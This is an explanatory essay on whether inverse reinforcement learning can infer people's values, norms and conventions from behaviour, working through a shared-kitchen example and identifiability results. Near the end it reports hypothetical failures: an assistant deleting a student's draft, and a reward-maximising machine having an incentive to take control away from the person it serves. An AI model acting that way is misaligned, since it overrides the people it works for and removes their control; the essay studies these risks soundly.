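# Can Inverse Reinforcement Learning Detect the Values and Conventions Behind Human Collaborators' Behaviour?

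## What is inverse reinforcement learning, and what would it have to detect?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods for working out what someone is trying to achieve from a record of what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation or action, and a computer learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. In IRL, the computer is given the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) presented three algorithms for solving it.

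Engineers have mostly used IRL to copy skills and predict routes. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes a well-known early case in which researchers estimated an expert helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 measured properties of flight, then used the result to train a remote-controlled helicopter until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. The largest published application known to Rawat and Rust (*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) is at Google Maps, where engineers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. This improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent, and the engineers did not need to know why travellers preferred some routes to others.

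The more ambitious use of IRL comes from AI safety. In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) asked how a powerful AI system could act on human values when nobody can write those values down. Their example was a utility function that covers an entire body of law. They argued that even a literal rendering of the law is out of reach and would work badly anyway, because legislators write laws for readers who already share a background of values and will apply the text flexibly. They suggested that IRL "may offer a viable approach", in which the system would watch a rational or nearly rational person and infer what that person prefers. The suggestion takes up one hedged sentence in a long research agenda and has no experiment to support it, but the idea has lasted. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek,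 Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) still present IRL as a way for AI systems to learn human values and preferences, though they call the assumption that people act almost optimally "a big limitation".

People appear to do something similar. Collette, Pauli and colleagues (2017), in *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, scanned 43 people while they watched others choose between slot machines that paid out food. The participants never saw the payouts, but they had learned beforehand which foods each player liked. One player shared their tastes and another did not. When their own turn came, participants found the best machine for themselves about equally often after watching either player, although they did somewhat worse overall after watching the one with different tastes. A model in which they worked out each machine's hidden odds fitted their choices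 better than models of imitation did. Activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which earlier studies had tied to thinking about other minds, tracked what an option was worth to the player, not to the observer.

So people can reason backwards from someone else's choices. But Collette's participants already knew the players' preferences and had to learn about the machines. An observer who wants to learn a colleague's values has the opposite problem and must infer the preferences.

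### The kitchen as a decision process

Take two cooks making onion soup at a shared counter. One of them is holding an onion and can keep it or pass it to the other. To apply IRL, a researcher first describes the kitchen as a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of sequential choice with five parts:

- a set of states, here where each cook stands, what each is holding and what is in the pot;
- a set of actions, such as walking, chopping, keeping the onion or passing it;
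- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′ (a pass usually puts the onion in the colleague's hand and occasionally on the floor);
- a reward R(s, a);
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

"Markov" means that the present state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. If the cook passes the onion because the colleague handed over a carrot ten minutes ago, the state has to include that earlier handover. Otherwise, no reward function on those states can represent returning a favour.

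A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a trajectory is a recorded sequence of states and actions. The value of a policy is the total discounted reward that it brings on average:

V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Researchers write Q(s, a) for the value of taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Suppose served soup is worth 10, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the soup reaches the table in four steps if the cook passes the onion and six if not. Then Q(pass) is 10 × 0.9⁴ = 6.56 and Q(keep) is 10 × 0.9⁶ = 5.31, so a cook who cares only about soup will pass the onion.

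The IRL problem is this same model with the reward missing. As Arora and Doshi define it, the observer has the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and a set of trajectories (or the person's whole policy), and has to find the reward function that best explains them. Usually the observer also assumes a form for the answer, most often a weighted sum of features:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₖfₖ(s, a)

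Each feature f is something measurable, such as soup served, steps walked or seconds the colleague spends waiting, and the algorithm estimates the weights w. The researcher picks the features. If none of them measures the colleague's waiting time, the algorithm cannot detect that the cook cares about it, however long the recording is.

### From twenty passes to a reward

Suppose the cook passes the onion in 20 of 100 chances and keeps it in the rest, all in what the observer has recorded as the same state. A perfect maximiser would nearly always have one best action in that state and would take it every time. It would sometimes pass and sometimes keep the onion only if both actions were worth exactly the same, which is an odd conclusion to draw about someone who keeps it four times out of five.

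The usual repair is Boltzmann rationality, the assumption that better actions are exponentially more likely:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions a′, and β measures how reliably the person picks the best one. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. With two actions the formula reduces to

ln[ P(pass) / P(keep) ] = β[ Q(pass) − Q(keep) ]

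The left-hand side, calculated from the record, is ln(0.20 / 0.80) = −1.39. If we ignore the soup and treat the pass as a choice with no later consequences, the gap in Q is the gap in reward. Keeping the onion is then worth 1.39 more to the cook than passing it if β is 1, but only 0.28 more if β is 5. Both combinations predict 20 passes in 100, because the record determines only the product of β and the gap. This is the mildest form of a deeper ambiguity. The estimate also has sampling error. With 100 chances, a 95 per cent interval for the gap at β = 1 runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. More observations would narrow that interval but would not determine β.

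With the soup reward included, the task goal alone favours passing by 6.56 − 5.31 = 1.25, so at β = 1 a cook who wanted only soup would pass 78 times in 100. This cook passes 20 times in 100, which implies that something worth about 2.63 counts against passing. An observer would have to look for the cook's preferences, values or rules in that remainder, but it also contains the observer's own mistakes. If passing doesn't save two steps in this kitchen, part of the 2.63 comes from an error about the kitchen, not from the cook.

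Economists use the same choice formula but derive and interpret it differently. In the models of sequential choice that Rawat and Rust survey, the person always picks the best action, but the choice looks random to an observer who can't see everything that makes it best. Much of the IRL literature instead attributes the randomness to the agent, as if the agent had a direct taste for varying its behaviour. The two interpretations give identical probabilities but very different explanations of the 20 passes in the cook example, which might be slips or might be the occasions when the colleague looked tired.

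### Three basic methods

Ng and Russell began from perfect optimality. Suppose that the observed policy takes action a₁ in every state (relabelling the actions makes this general) and that reward depends on the state alone. Write P₁ for the table of transition probabilities under a₁, Pₐ for the table under some other action, I for the identity matrix and R for the list of rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an explainer on the method, sets out, the policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

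(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state to someone who follows the policy. The condition therefore requires that no single departure from the policy leads, on average, to better states. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, including one that is zero everywhere. To choose among them, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the gap in value between the best and second-best actions as large as possible. They also added a penalty on large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. The search for a reward function then becomes a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

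Those two preferences are heuristics that come from the researchers, not from the person being observed. They could matter quite a lot in the kitchen, because a penalty of this kind tends to favour explanations with one big goal, such as serving soup, over ones made of many small courtesies.

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dropped perfect optimality and worked with whole trajectories. They add up the features along a trajectory τ to get f(τ), and when actions have certain outcomes they set

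P(τ | w) = exp(w · f(τ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over trajectories would reproduce the average feature counts in the data. This one has the greatest entropy among them, meaning that it commits to nothing beyond those averages. To fit the weights, the algorithm moves each one by the difference between the observed count of its feature and the count that the current weights predict. For the cook, take a single feature, "passed the onion", and start its weight at 0. The model then predicts 50 passes in 100 and the record has 20, so the weight falls, and it stops falling at −1.39. There is no separate β here. The size of the weights has absorbed it.

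Ziebart and colleagues tested inverse reinforcement learning on over 100,000 miles of GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They described each stretch of road with 22 features (road type, speed, lanes, kinds of turn) and predicted 7,403 trips that they had held back. Their model's most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4 per cent for a model that picked the fastest road. The gain is real but fairly modest, which suggests that most of what a taxi driver does already follows from wanting to reach the destination.

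The same behaviour can lead an observer to different conclusions, depending on whether their model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories or to single actions. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. Their model assigns probabilities to whole trajectories and gives each route a third of the trips. A Boltzmann rule applied turn by turn gives half the trips to the route with its own first turn and a quarter to each of the others. So if a driver takes that route half the time, the turn-by-turn model implies indifference, while the whole-trajectory model implies a preference for that route.

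Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave up on a single answer. They start with a prior probability for every candidate reward function and update it with each choice, using the Boltzmann rule as the likelihood:

P(R | data) ∝ P(R) × P(a₁ | s₁, R) × P(a₂ | s₂, R) × …

Here a₁, a₂, … are the actions in the order the observer saw them. Suppose the observer starts out thinking the cook is equally likely to be indifferent, passing half the time, or reluctant, passing a fifth of the time. After one pass in five chances, the probability that the cook is reluctant rises from 50 to 72 per cent. After 20 passes in 100 chances, the odds in favour of reluctance are over a hundred million to one. The observer is then nearly certain about the size of the gap but still doesn't know the cause of the reluctance, because neither hypothesis includes a cause.

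The prior can also include background knowledge. Ramachandran and Amir suggest one shape of prior for problems where most states have almost no reward and another for planning problems with a few valuable goals. They also proved that Ng and Russell's older algorithm is a special case of their method. When the person's policy is optimal and fully known, that algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior, which favours rewards near zero. On simulated agents in random environments of 10 to 1,000 states, the Bayesian estimates were closer to the true rewards than Ng and Russell's were. This comparison is only possible in simulation, because a human's true reward function is unknown.

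### What one pass could express

A weight of −1.39 on passing describes behaviour. People have separate names for the things they want to know about a collaborator, and the weight doesn't distinguish between them.

The task goal is the outcome the shared activity is meant to produce, here the soup. A personal preference is something one person likes or dislikes about outcomes or ways of working without thinking that others ought to feel the same, such as a cook's hatred of chopping onions. Someone who holds a moral value thinks that something is worth promoting or respecting, and that other people have a reason to promote or respect it too.

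Social norms and conventions depend on what other people do and expect. On the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, a rule is a social norm in a group when enough members know it and prefer to follow it, provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe enough others think they should, sometimes with a penalty for those who don't. A convention, in David Lewis's sense, is one of several patterns of behaviour that would solve a coordination problem about equally well, and people keep to it because they expect everyone else to. Driving on the left is the standard example. People don't need the threat of disapproval to follow a convention, since anyone who departs from it alone is worse off.

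The cook may pass the onion to get the soup ready sooner, because they hate chopping, or to return the favour for the carrot. They might also think it unfair for their colleague to stand idle and take the blame for a late order. The kitchen may have a rule that whoever stands by the crate hands out the vegetables, and people may grumble at anyone who hoards them. Or the two cooks may have settled into a pattern in which the left-hand cook passes and the right-hand cook chops, though the reverse would have worked just as well. The recording contains the same state and action in every case. If the reward function has only one feature for passing, that feature's weight combines all these reasons.

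People can also act differently while following the same norm. Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) give an example in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, a critique of the proposal by Russell and colleagues. One person may call a nurse for someone in pain, while another rushes over to hold their hand. The actions look contradictory, but both follow the norm of attending to people who are suffering.

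### Three standards of success

Whether IRL can "detect" any of this depends on what counts as detection, and researchers have meant at least three different things by it.

The easiest standard to meet is predicting behaviour in the same setting. The researcher fits a reward function to part of the record and checks its predictions against the rest, as Ziebart and colleagues did with the taxi trips. Arora and Doshi describe a common score, the share of recorded choices that the learned policy reproduces. They point out that this score can mislead, because two policies can differ in a single state that decides whether the task succeeds. A policy can also score well without the right reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) showed that its algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even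 though it may never recover that function. Successful imitation may be enough for flying a helicopter, but it is weak evidence of what the cook values.

Predicting behaviour in a new setting requires more, and it is the main reason to infer rewards. Ng and Russell, as quoted in The Gradient, called the reward function the most "succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". A policy specifies what the cook should do in this kitchen, so it may be useless if the stove is moved, even though the cook still wants soup. Rawat and Rust describe the same aim in economics. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, with so little variation that past data could not show what a lower rate would do. Economists therefore estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and used them to compute what would happen under other rates. Such forecasts depend on the assumption that preferences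 stay the same when the tax changes.

In the kitchen, new settings can help distinguish between the explanations for passing. If the onions come ready-chopped, a cook who passed because they dislike chopping no longer has a reason to. If a machine that cannot be tired or blamed replaces the colleague, care for the colleague is no longer a reason to pass. If a new partner is used to the opposite pattern, a cook who was following a convention should switch once both know what to expect. A model with a single weight on passing predicts no change in any of these cases.

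The most demanding standard is recovering the person's reason for acting. Arnold and colleagues illustrate it with a robot that has learned to stand in line. If asked what it is doing, the robot might say that it is doing what it learned "standing in line" to be. It might also say that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a line works. The last two answers give a purpose and a norm, and Arnold and colleagues think that tracking someone's preferences supplies neither.

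A reward function can predict behaviour very well without identifying the values behind it. Two cooks could both have kept passing the onion through every change so far, one out of kindness and the other for fear of reproach. A reward function fitted to either cook would have predicted both correctly. It might fail on the first evening when nobody could find out who had kept the onion, because the second cook would no longer have reproach to fear.

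## Can behaviour separate what people value from their mistakes and beliefs?

The kind cook and the fearful cook looked alike because they had not yet been in a situation where their motives would lead to different actions. More than one reward function fits a cook's behaviour even in the case that most favours the observer. In that case, the observer knows exactly how the cook turns wants into actions. The cook follows the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, discounts the future at γ = 0.9 and has no false beliefs about the kitchen. The observer also has an endless recording, and so knows how often the cook takes each action in each state.

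### Rewards that fit the same behaviour

Some of the remaining ambiguity in the rewards is harmless. Doubling every reward wouldn't change what a perfect maximiser does, though for this cook the known β fixes the scale. Adding the same constant to every reward also changes nothing, as long as the cook can't collect more of it by making the shift longer. States the cook never enters are more worrying. If the cook has never been in the cold store, any reward for being there fits the recording.

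Potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and two colleagues described in 1999, is harder to spot. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward to

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that comes next. On entering a state the cook gains γ times its potential. One step later the cook pays the full potential back, but by then rewards count for only γ times as much, so the two amounts cancel.

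The cook who passes the onion 20 times in 100 has a gap of −1.39 between passing and keeping. The reward function R assigns this whole gap to the act of passing. R′ is R shaped by a potential that is 2 in the state where the colleague holds the onion and 0 in every other state.

| | Reward for passing | Reward for the next step, while the colleague has the onion | Total when the cook decides |
|---|---|---|---|
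| R | −1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |
| R′ | +0.41 | −2 | 0.41 − 0.9 × 2 = −1.39 |

Keeping the onion is worth 0 under both R and R′, so both predict 20 passes in 100. But R describes someone who dislikes giving things away, while R′ describes someone who likes giving but strongly dislikes what the colleague does to an onion.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward function that fits a given policy. They used a close relative of the Boltzmann model, in which the person collects a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping their behaviour varied. Pick any number v(s) for the value of each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed policy π:

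R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states. We can estimate π from observed behaviour, but not v. In a kitchen with 1,000 states and five actions, the reward function has 5,000 entries. The action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so behaviour provides only 4,000 independent numbers, leaving 1,000 undetermined. This ambiguity arises because an action's Q-value combines the reward the cook gets now with the reward the cook expects later.

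In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) also let the reward depend on where an action leads, and found another way that rewards can differ without changing behaviour. Suppose one pass in 20 ends on the floor. An average reward of −1.39 for passing could mean that the cook dislikes every pass by that amount, or that a clean pass has a reward of 0 and a dropped onion has a reward of −27.8. Only the average affects the cook's choice, so we can move reward between the possible results of an action as long as the average stays the same. Skalse and Abate proved that two reward functions give the same Boltzmann-rational policy exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. The same is true for the model with the bonus.

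An observer learns less from a cook who never errs, because the cook's behaviour shows which actions are best but not how the others compare. A cook who always passes the onion might slightly dislike keeping it and strongly dislike throwing it away, or the reverse. Occasional mistakes help because their frequencies show how bad the cook thinks each one is.

The remaining ambiguity doesn't matter in the kitchen where the observer learned the reward, because all the reward functions that fit a Boltzmann-rational cook rank every possible policy in the same order. In a new kitchen, they may rank policies differently. Skalse and Abate proved that if the transition probabilities change in even one state, two rewards that fitted the old behaviour equally well can be at distance 1 in the new setting, the maximum on their scale from 0 to 1. Any change in the discount factor has the same effect, provided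 that actions affect what happens next.

The dropped onion shows why tiny changes are enough. Adding 1,000 to the reward for a clean pass and subtracting 19,000 from the reward for a dropped one leaves the average reward unchanged at a drop rate of 5 per cent (950 − 950). At 4 per cent, the average rises by 200, which outweighs everything else the cook cares about. Potential shaping behaves the same way when the discount factor changes.

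A sensible observer would dismiss a reward of −19,000 for a dropped onion. The theorems give guarantees, so they concern the worst reward function that fits the behaviour, and an observer whose prior favours moderate rewards will often do much better. But that improvement comes from the prior, not from watching the cook. A prior against enormous rewards also doesn't help the observer choose between R and R′ in the table, because the rewards in both are of ordinary size.

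### What a second kitchen adds

Suppose the same cook moves to a kitchen where a chute carries passed onions straight into the pot, so nobody handles them. Suppose also that the cook's reward for passing is the same wherever the onion ends up. In the old kitchen, the recording determined only the reward for passing plus 0.9 times the reward for the next step. In the new kitchen, the reward for the next step drops out. If the cook still passes 20 times in 100, passing is worth −1.39. If the cook now passes 60 times in 100, passing is worth +0.41, and the cook disliked the colleague's handling of the onion.

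Cao and colleagues proved the general version, in which the policy is observed in two environments with the same reward but different transition probabilities or discount factors. If the environments differ enough, at most one reward function fits both policies, up to an added constant. Whether they differ enough depends on a system of equations, with one equation for every pair of state and action and two unknown values for every state, one per environment. The equations must determine everything except constants, and they usually do when there are more than two actions whose effects vary. For perfect maximisers, Cao and colleagues cite a similar result that needs suitably chosen environments and determines the reward only up to its scale and an added constant.

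This is the most encouraging theorem in the area, but a kitchen might not meet its conditions. If the two environments are nearly alike, small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward. The reward also has to be the same in both environments and depend only on the state and action. A cook who cares whether the onion lands safely breaks that last condition, because a change in the drop rate changes the average reward for passing. Above all, the observer still has to know how the cook chooses actions.

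### When the observer doesn't know how people choose

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that last assumption. They describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it contains all of the person's skill, laziness, bias and confusion. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

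They assume the observer knows the policy π completely, so further observation can't help. The task is to split π into a planner and a reward. Their first theorem, which has an undisputed one-line proof, shows that any reward function R is compatible with π, because a planner can ignore R and always return π.

Take a cook who always keeps the onion. These pairs all fit perfectly:

- The cook wants nothing at all and keeps the onion out of fixed habit. The reward is zero everywhere and the planner ignores it.
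- The cook wants, at each moment, exactly what they do at that moment. The reward is 1 for the observed action and 0 for any other, and the planner takes whatever pays best right now.
- The cook wants the opposite of everything they do, and always picks the action that pays worst.

Nobody would believe any of these about a colleague. There is also a reversed twin for every pair that we would believe. Write −p for the planner that treats any reward function as if its sign were flipped, so that (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

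(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

The behaviour of a fairly sensible cook who likes having onions to hand also fits a cook who hates having them to hand and fairly reliably brings about what they hate. An assistant that chose the wrong explanation would work to bring about what the cook dislikes.

The standard remedy in machine learning is to prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and argue that this preference would favour the absurd pairs. Running the planner on the reward gives π, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than π itself. The three absurd pairs need only π and a few more lines of code, which puts them close to the minimum. A believable pair also has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates, for instance why irrelevant numbers sway what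 people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It must also settle what counts as irrational. People disagree about this across cultures, and even one person's answers can change with the order of the questions.

That last step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann say that their case for it is mostly qualitative, and a short, accurate theory of human irrationality would undermine it. The result also depends on the programming language, because the true pair could be the shortest program in a contrived enough language. But the problem of the reversed twin doesn't depend on the conjecture. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes two minus signs, so the two pairs are about equally simple in any reasonable language, however simple the true pair is.

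Armstrong and Mindermann give an example that doesn't need a perverse planner. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had that hand, and Alice calls. She may want his money and think, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet Alice is rational under both explanations, which assume different judgements of Bob's cards. We could watch her play when she knows what Bob holds, but we would then be assuming that her aims and her way of reasoning stay the same from hand to hand.

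### Which assumptions would be enough?

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs assumptions about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that observation alone can't supply these "normative assumptions". They compare this to David Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is. They do not conclude that the task is hopeless, but how much the observer has to assume remains an open question.

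Suppose the observer assumes only that people do better than chance at getting what they want. This rules out the reversed twin of every believable pair, as well as the cook who always picks the option they value least. The assumption is hard to seriously dispute as a description of people at work. But it does not settle which of the two stories about Alice is true, and it does not rule out the cook who wants exactly what they do at each moment.

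Human psychology is the obvious place to look for the rest. People often agree when they explain each other's behaviour, and since the theorem applies to them too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, tried to write down some of these assumptions. Their simulated person can have false beliefs and can discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full worth. With k = 1 and delays in days, $110 in 31 days beats $100 in 30 days (3.44 against 3.23), but $100 today beats $110 tomorrow (100 against 55). Someone who discounts this way makes plans and then abandons them. The algorithm uses a few actions to estimate the person's preferences, beliefs, discounting and noise jointly.

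In an example from Evans and colleagues, a person chooses where to eat three times, going to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A standard model infers that the person prefers doughnuts, as counting visits would also suggest. Their model instead gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café and gave in to temptation when the route went past the doughnut shop. That is not much above even odds, and the figure depends on how much random noise the model allows.

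Evans and colleagues then asked 120 people to rate explanations of similar routes. Participants gave the top rating to giving in to temptation when someone set out for the café and stopped for doughnuts, and to avoiding temptation when someone took a longer way round. So people use the kind of explanation that the model contains. But the participants had already watched two episodes that suggested a preference for the café, so the experiment is better evidence of how people explain a departure from a known preference than of how they discover the preference. It also takes human judgement as the standard, and people who share an assumption can all be wrong.

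An alternative is to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give the example of a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student misjudged the time, and nobody would infer that they enjoy losing sleep for a deadline they then miss. Shah and colleagues replaced the fixed model of choice with a neural network that learns to plan as the person does. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but this is not enough, because someone who consistently planned to minimise the opposite reward would behave identically. They therefore also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows the person's true reward in some of the tasks.

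Shah and colleagues tested this on simulated agents in small grid worlds. Some of the agents gave in to nearby rewards, some misjudged risks and some looked only a few steps ahead. Learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and the resulting loss was much larger than the gain, even when the network could train on tasks with known rewards. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, systems would need a mixture of learning and built-in knowledge of human biases.

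The inaccuracy came from 2019 neural networks and could shrink with better ones. The need for known rewards is harder to remove. An observer can easily learn how a cook misjudges time by setting a task with a known goal, such as making soup as fast as possible. But finding a task in which we already know how much the cook values fairness is much harder. If people make different kinds of errors about fairness than about soup, what the observer learns about one won't apply to the other.

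### Getting the person slightly wrong

In practice, researchers choose a model of human choice and hope that it is close enough. Steinhardt and Evans, in a post for the AI Alignment Forum's series on value learning, write that an observer can easily misjudge a person's abilities, knowledge and long-term plans. If someone can't take an action but the observer thinks they can, the observer will infer that they prefer not to take it. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will conclude that they wanted a walk. Even recognising an action can involve a contested judgement, such as whether a pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex is expressing a value.

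Steinhardt and Evans also simulated procrastination. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last possible day. A standard model assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has put the task off for six days, this model assigns a very high probability to the false conclusion that finishing is worth less to her than the effort it takes. When she does finish, its estimate returns roughly to where it started, because it now attributes all her behaviour to noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to the false conclusion.

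A model can predict behaviour well and still be wrong about what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who does something boring for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model on which the person simply enjoys boring work is right 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but a few small mistakes about how the work leads to the goal would make it less accurate than the false model. Steinhardt and Evans grant that a person working towards a goal does boring work in a distinctive way, and that a good model would pick up the difference, but they point out that simple models of word order predicted text better than models built on grammar for years.

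Even a slightly wrong model of a person can lead to large errors in the inferred reward. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong and Bhatia (2022) find that a small bias in behaviour, if deliberately chosen as the worst case, can make this error arbitrarily large. Under further assumptions, though, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the human model, so improving the model would reliably improve the inferences. They report support for this from control tasks with simulated and human data. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, also found that a wrong model can cause large errors, which shrink as the model improves.

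Skalse and Abate are less hopeful. They object that Hong and Bhatia's reassuring result measures the difference between rewards in a way that doesn't track differences in behaviour, and that it assumes a single best-fitting reward. They add that many of the results rest on a technical condition that nobody has shown to hold in ordinary cases. Their own theorems show exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. If the observer assumes perfect optimality, the model tolerates no errors. If the observer assumes Boltzmann rationality, a wrong β is harmless, and the observer will still identify the best policy under any other pattern of noise, provided that the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

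Under that proviso, an observer can safely learn from a clumsy cook who usually does the right thing, but not from someone whose bias makes the worse action the usual one, such as Alice, who does the wrong thing by her own standards on eight days out of nine. Skalse and Abate show that any error about the discount factor or how the kitchen works, however small, can make the inferred reward badly wrong in some cases. They also prove that small errors in the observed policy can have this effect under any continuous model of choice, though they note that the proof relies on people who are close to indifferent about everything. As before, these worst cases rule out a general guarantee but don't establish how often an observer of real cooks would go wrong.

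A more everyday source of error is that people don't plan with the whole situation in mind. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, give the example of a pedestrian who stands in a bike lane because they haven't registered that it is one. An observer who assumes that they have might conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them. Rane and colleagues bound the harm from ignoring such simplified pictures. The loss in performance is at most

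γ · Rmax / (1 − γ)² × (the largest mismatch between the real transition probabilities and the person's picture of them)

where Rmax is the size of the largest reward. At γ = 0.9 the factor in front is 90. If rewards never exceed 1 and the person misplaces 5 per cent of the probability for some action, the mismatch is 0.1 and the bound is 9, when no policy could earn more than 10 in total. So a small gap in someone's picture of the kitchen could in principle ruin the inference almost completely.

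They then showed it happening in a simulation. A person walks through grids of solid blocks, some with light-coloured notches that serve as shortcuts. The person prefers a pink goal to a yellow one but doesn't realise that notches are passable. In two of the three grids, the pink goal can be reached only through notches, so the person goes to yellow. Standard IRL confidently inferred a preference for yellow. A version that jointly estimated the person's reward and their beliefs about the grid inferred the true preference for pink.

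When Rane and colleagues gave the same task to 100 people, 70 per cent got this hard case right, against 98 or 99 per cent in the three easier ones. Across the four cases, human answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint model and at 0.757 with standard IRL, but four data points are weak evidence. The experimenters also gave participants the normative assumptions by telling them that some walkers might overlook the notches and that everyone heads for their favourite colour if they think they can reach it. With those assumptions, most people could interpret the walker's behaviour correctly, but 30 per cent still mistook the detour for a preference.

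### Lapses that look like values, and values that look like lapses

For task goals, mistakes of this kind are often easy to catch, because everyone can see whether the soup gets made. For values, there may be no such outcome to check. The cook who passes the onion 20 times in 100 might gladly share but be so busy that they notice the waiting colleague in only 25 of the 100 chances. If they pass the onion four times in five when they notice and never when they don't, that makes 20 passes. An observer who assumes that the cook always notices will infer a gap of −1.39, a reluctance to share. An observer who models the lapses correctly will infer +1.39, a willingness to share. The sign flips, as it did for Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed twin, although this cook is only inattentive, not perverse.

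The opposite error is to treat a value as a mistake. Suppose a cook chops slowly by hand so that an apprentice can follow. If the reward function includes only soup, a model that allows for poor planning will attribute the slowness to poor planning. Moral values are especially prone to this error because acting on them often requires a sacrifice, and a sacrifice with no visible benefit looks like a mistake to an observer. A richer model of human error therefore isn't always better, since each bias it adds is another way to misread a value as a mistake.

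Better data would help explain the busy cook's behaviour, but wouldn't settle the question. If a camera showed that all 20 passes followed a glance at the colleague, inattention would become a much more plausible explanation. But people can also choose whether to glance. A cook who keeps their eyes down to avoid feeling obliged to share would produce the same record as one who is absorbed in chopping. To tell them apart, the observer needs another normative assumption, about when not noticing is innocent.

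The two errors cause different kinds of harm. An assistant that mistakes a lapse for a value will help the person repeat it. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that infers that a student enjoys long nights of writing, and deletes the draft so that the student can write it again. An assistant that mistakes a value for a lapse will try to correct it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a machine designed to maximise an irrational person's reward has an incentive to take control away from them. In the kitchen, that machine would take over the chopping, so the apprentice would not learn to do it.

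## Can it learn how a person likes to do a shared task?

A cook's preferred order of work can be easier to infer than the slow cook's concern for an apprentice. Suppose one cook likes to chop six onions before passing any to a colleague at the stove, and another passes each onion as soon as it is ready. If both orders take equally long, the colleague makes the same soup either way. The reward for soup is then the same, so the order shows something else about the cook. The observer already knows the goal, has only a few sensible orders to compare, and can watch the cook make the same choice every evening. Neither order is a mistake, which avoids much of the difficulty of inferring preferences from irrational planners. The cook can object if the observer guesses wrong, and nobody else has to share the cook's taste.

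Roboticists have worked on this problem for more than a decade, mostly with assembly tasks, where someone else decides what to build and the worker has some freedom in how to build it.

### Sorting partners into types

*Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) assumes that most people follow one of a few overall strategies. The robot learns these strategies from earlier partners, then works out which one a new partner is using. This avoids the need to collect a lot of data from each new partner.

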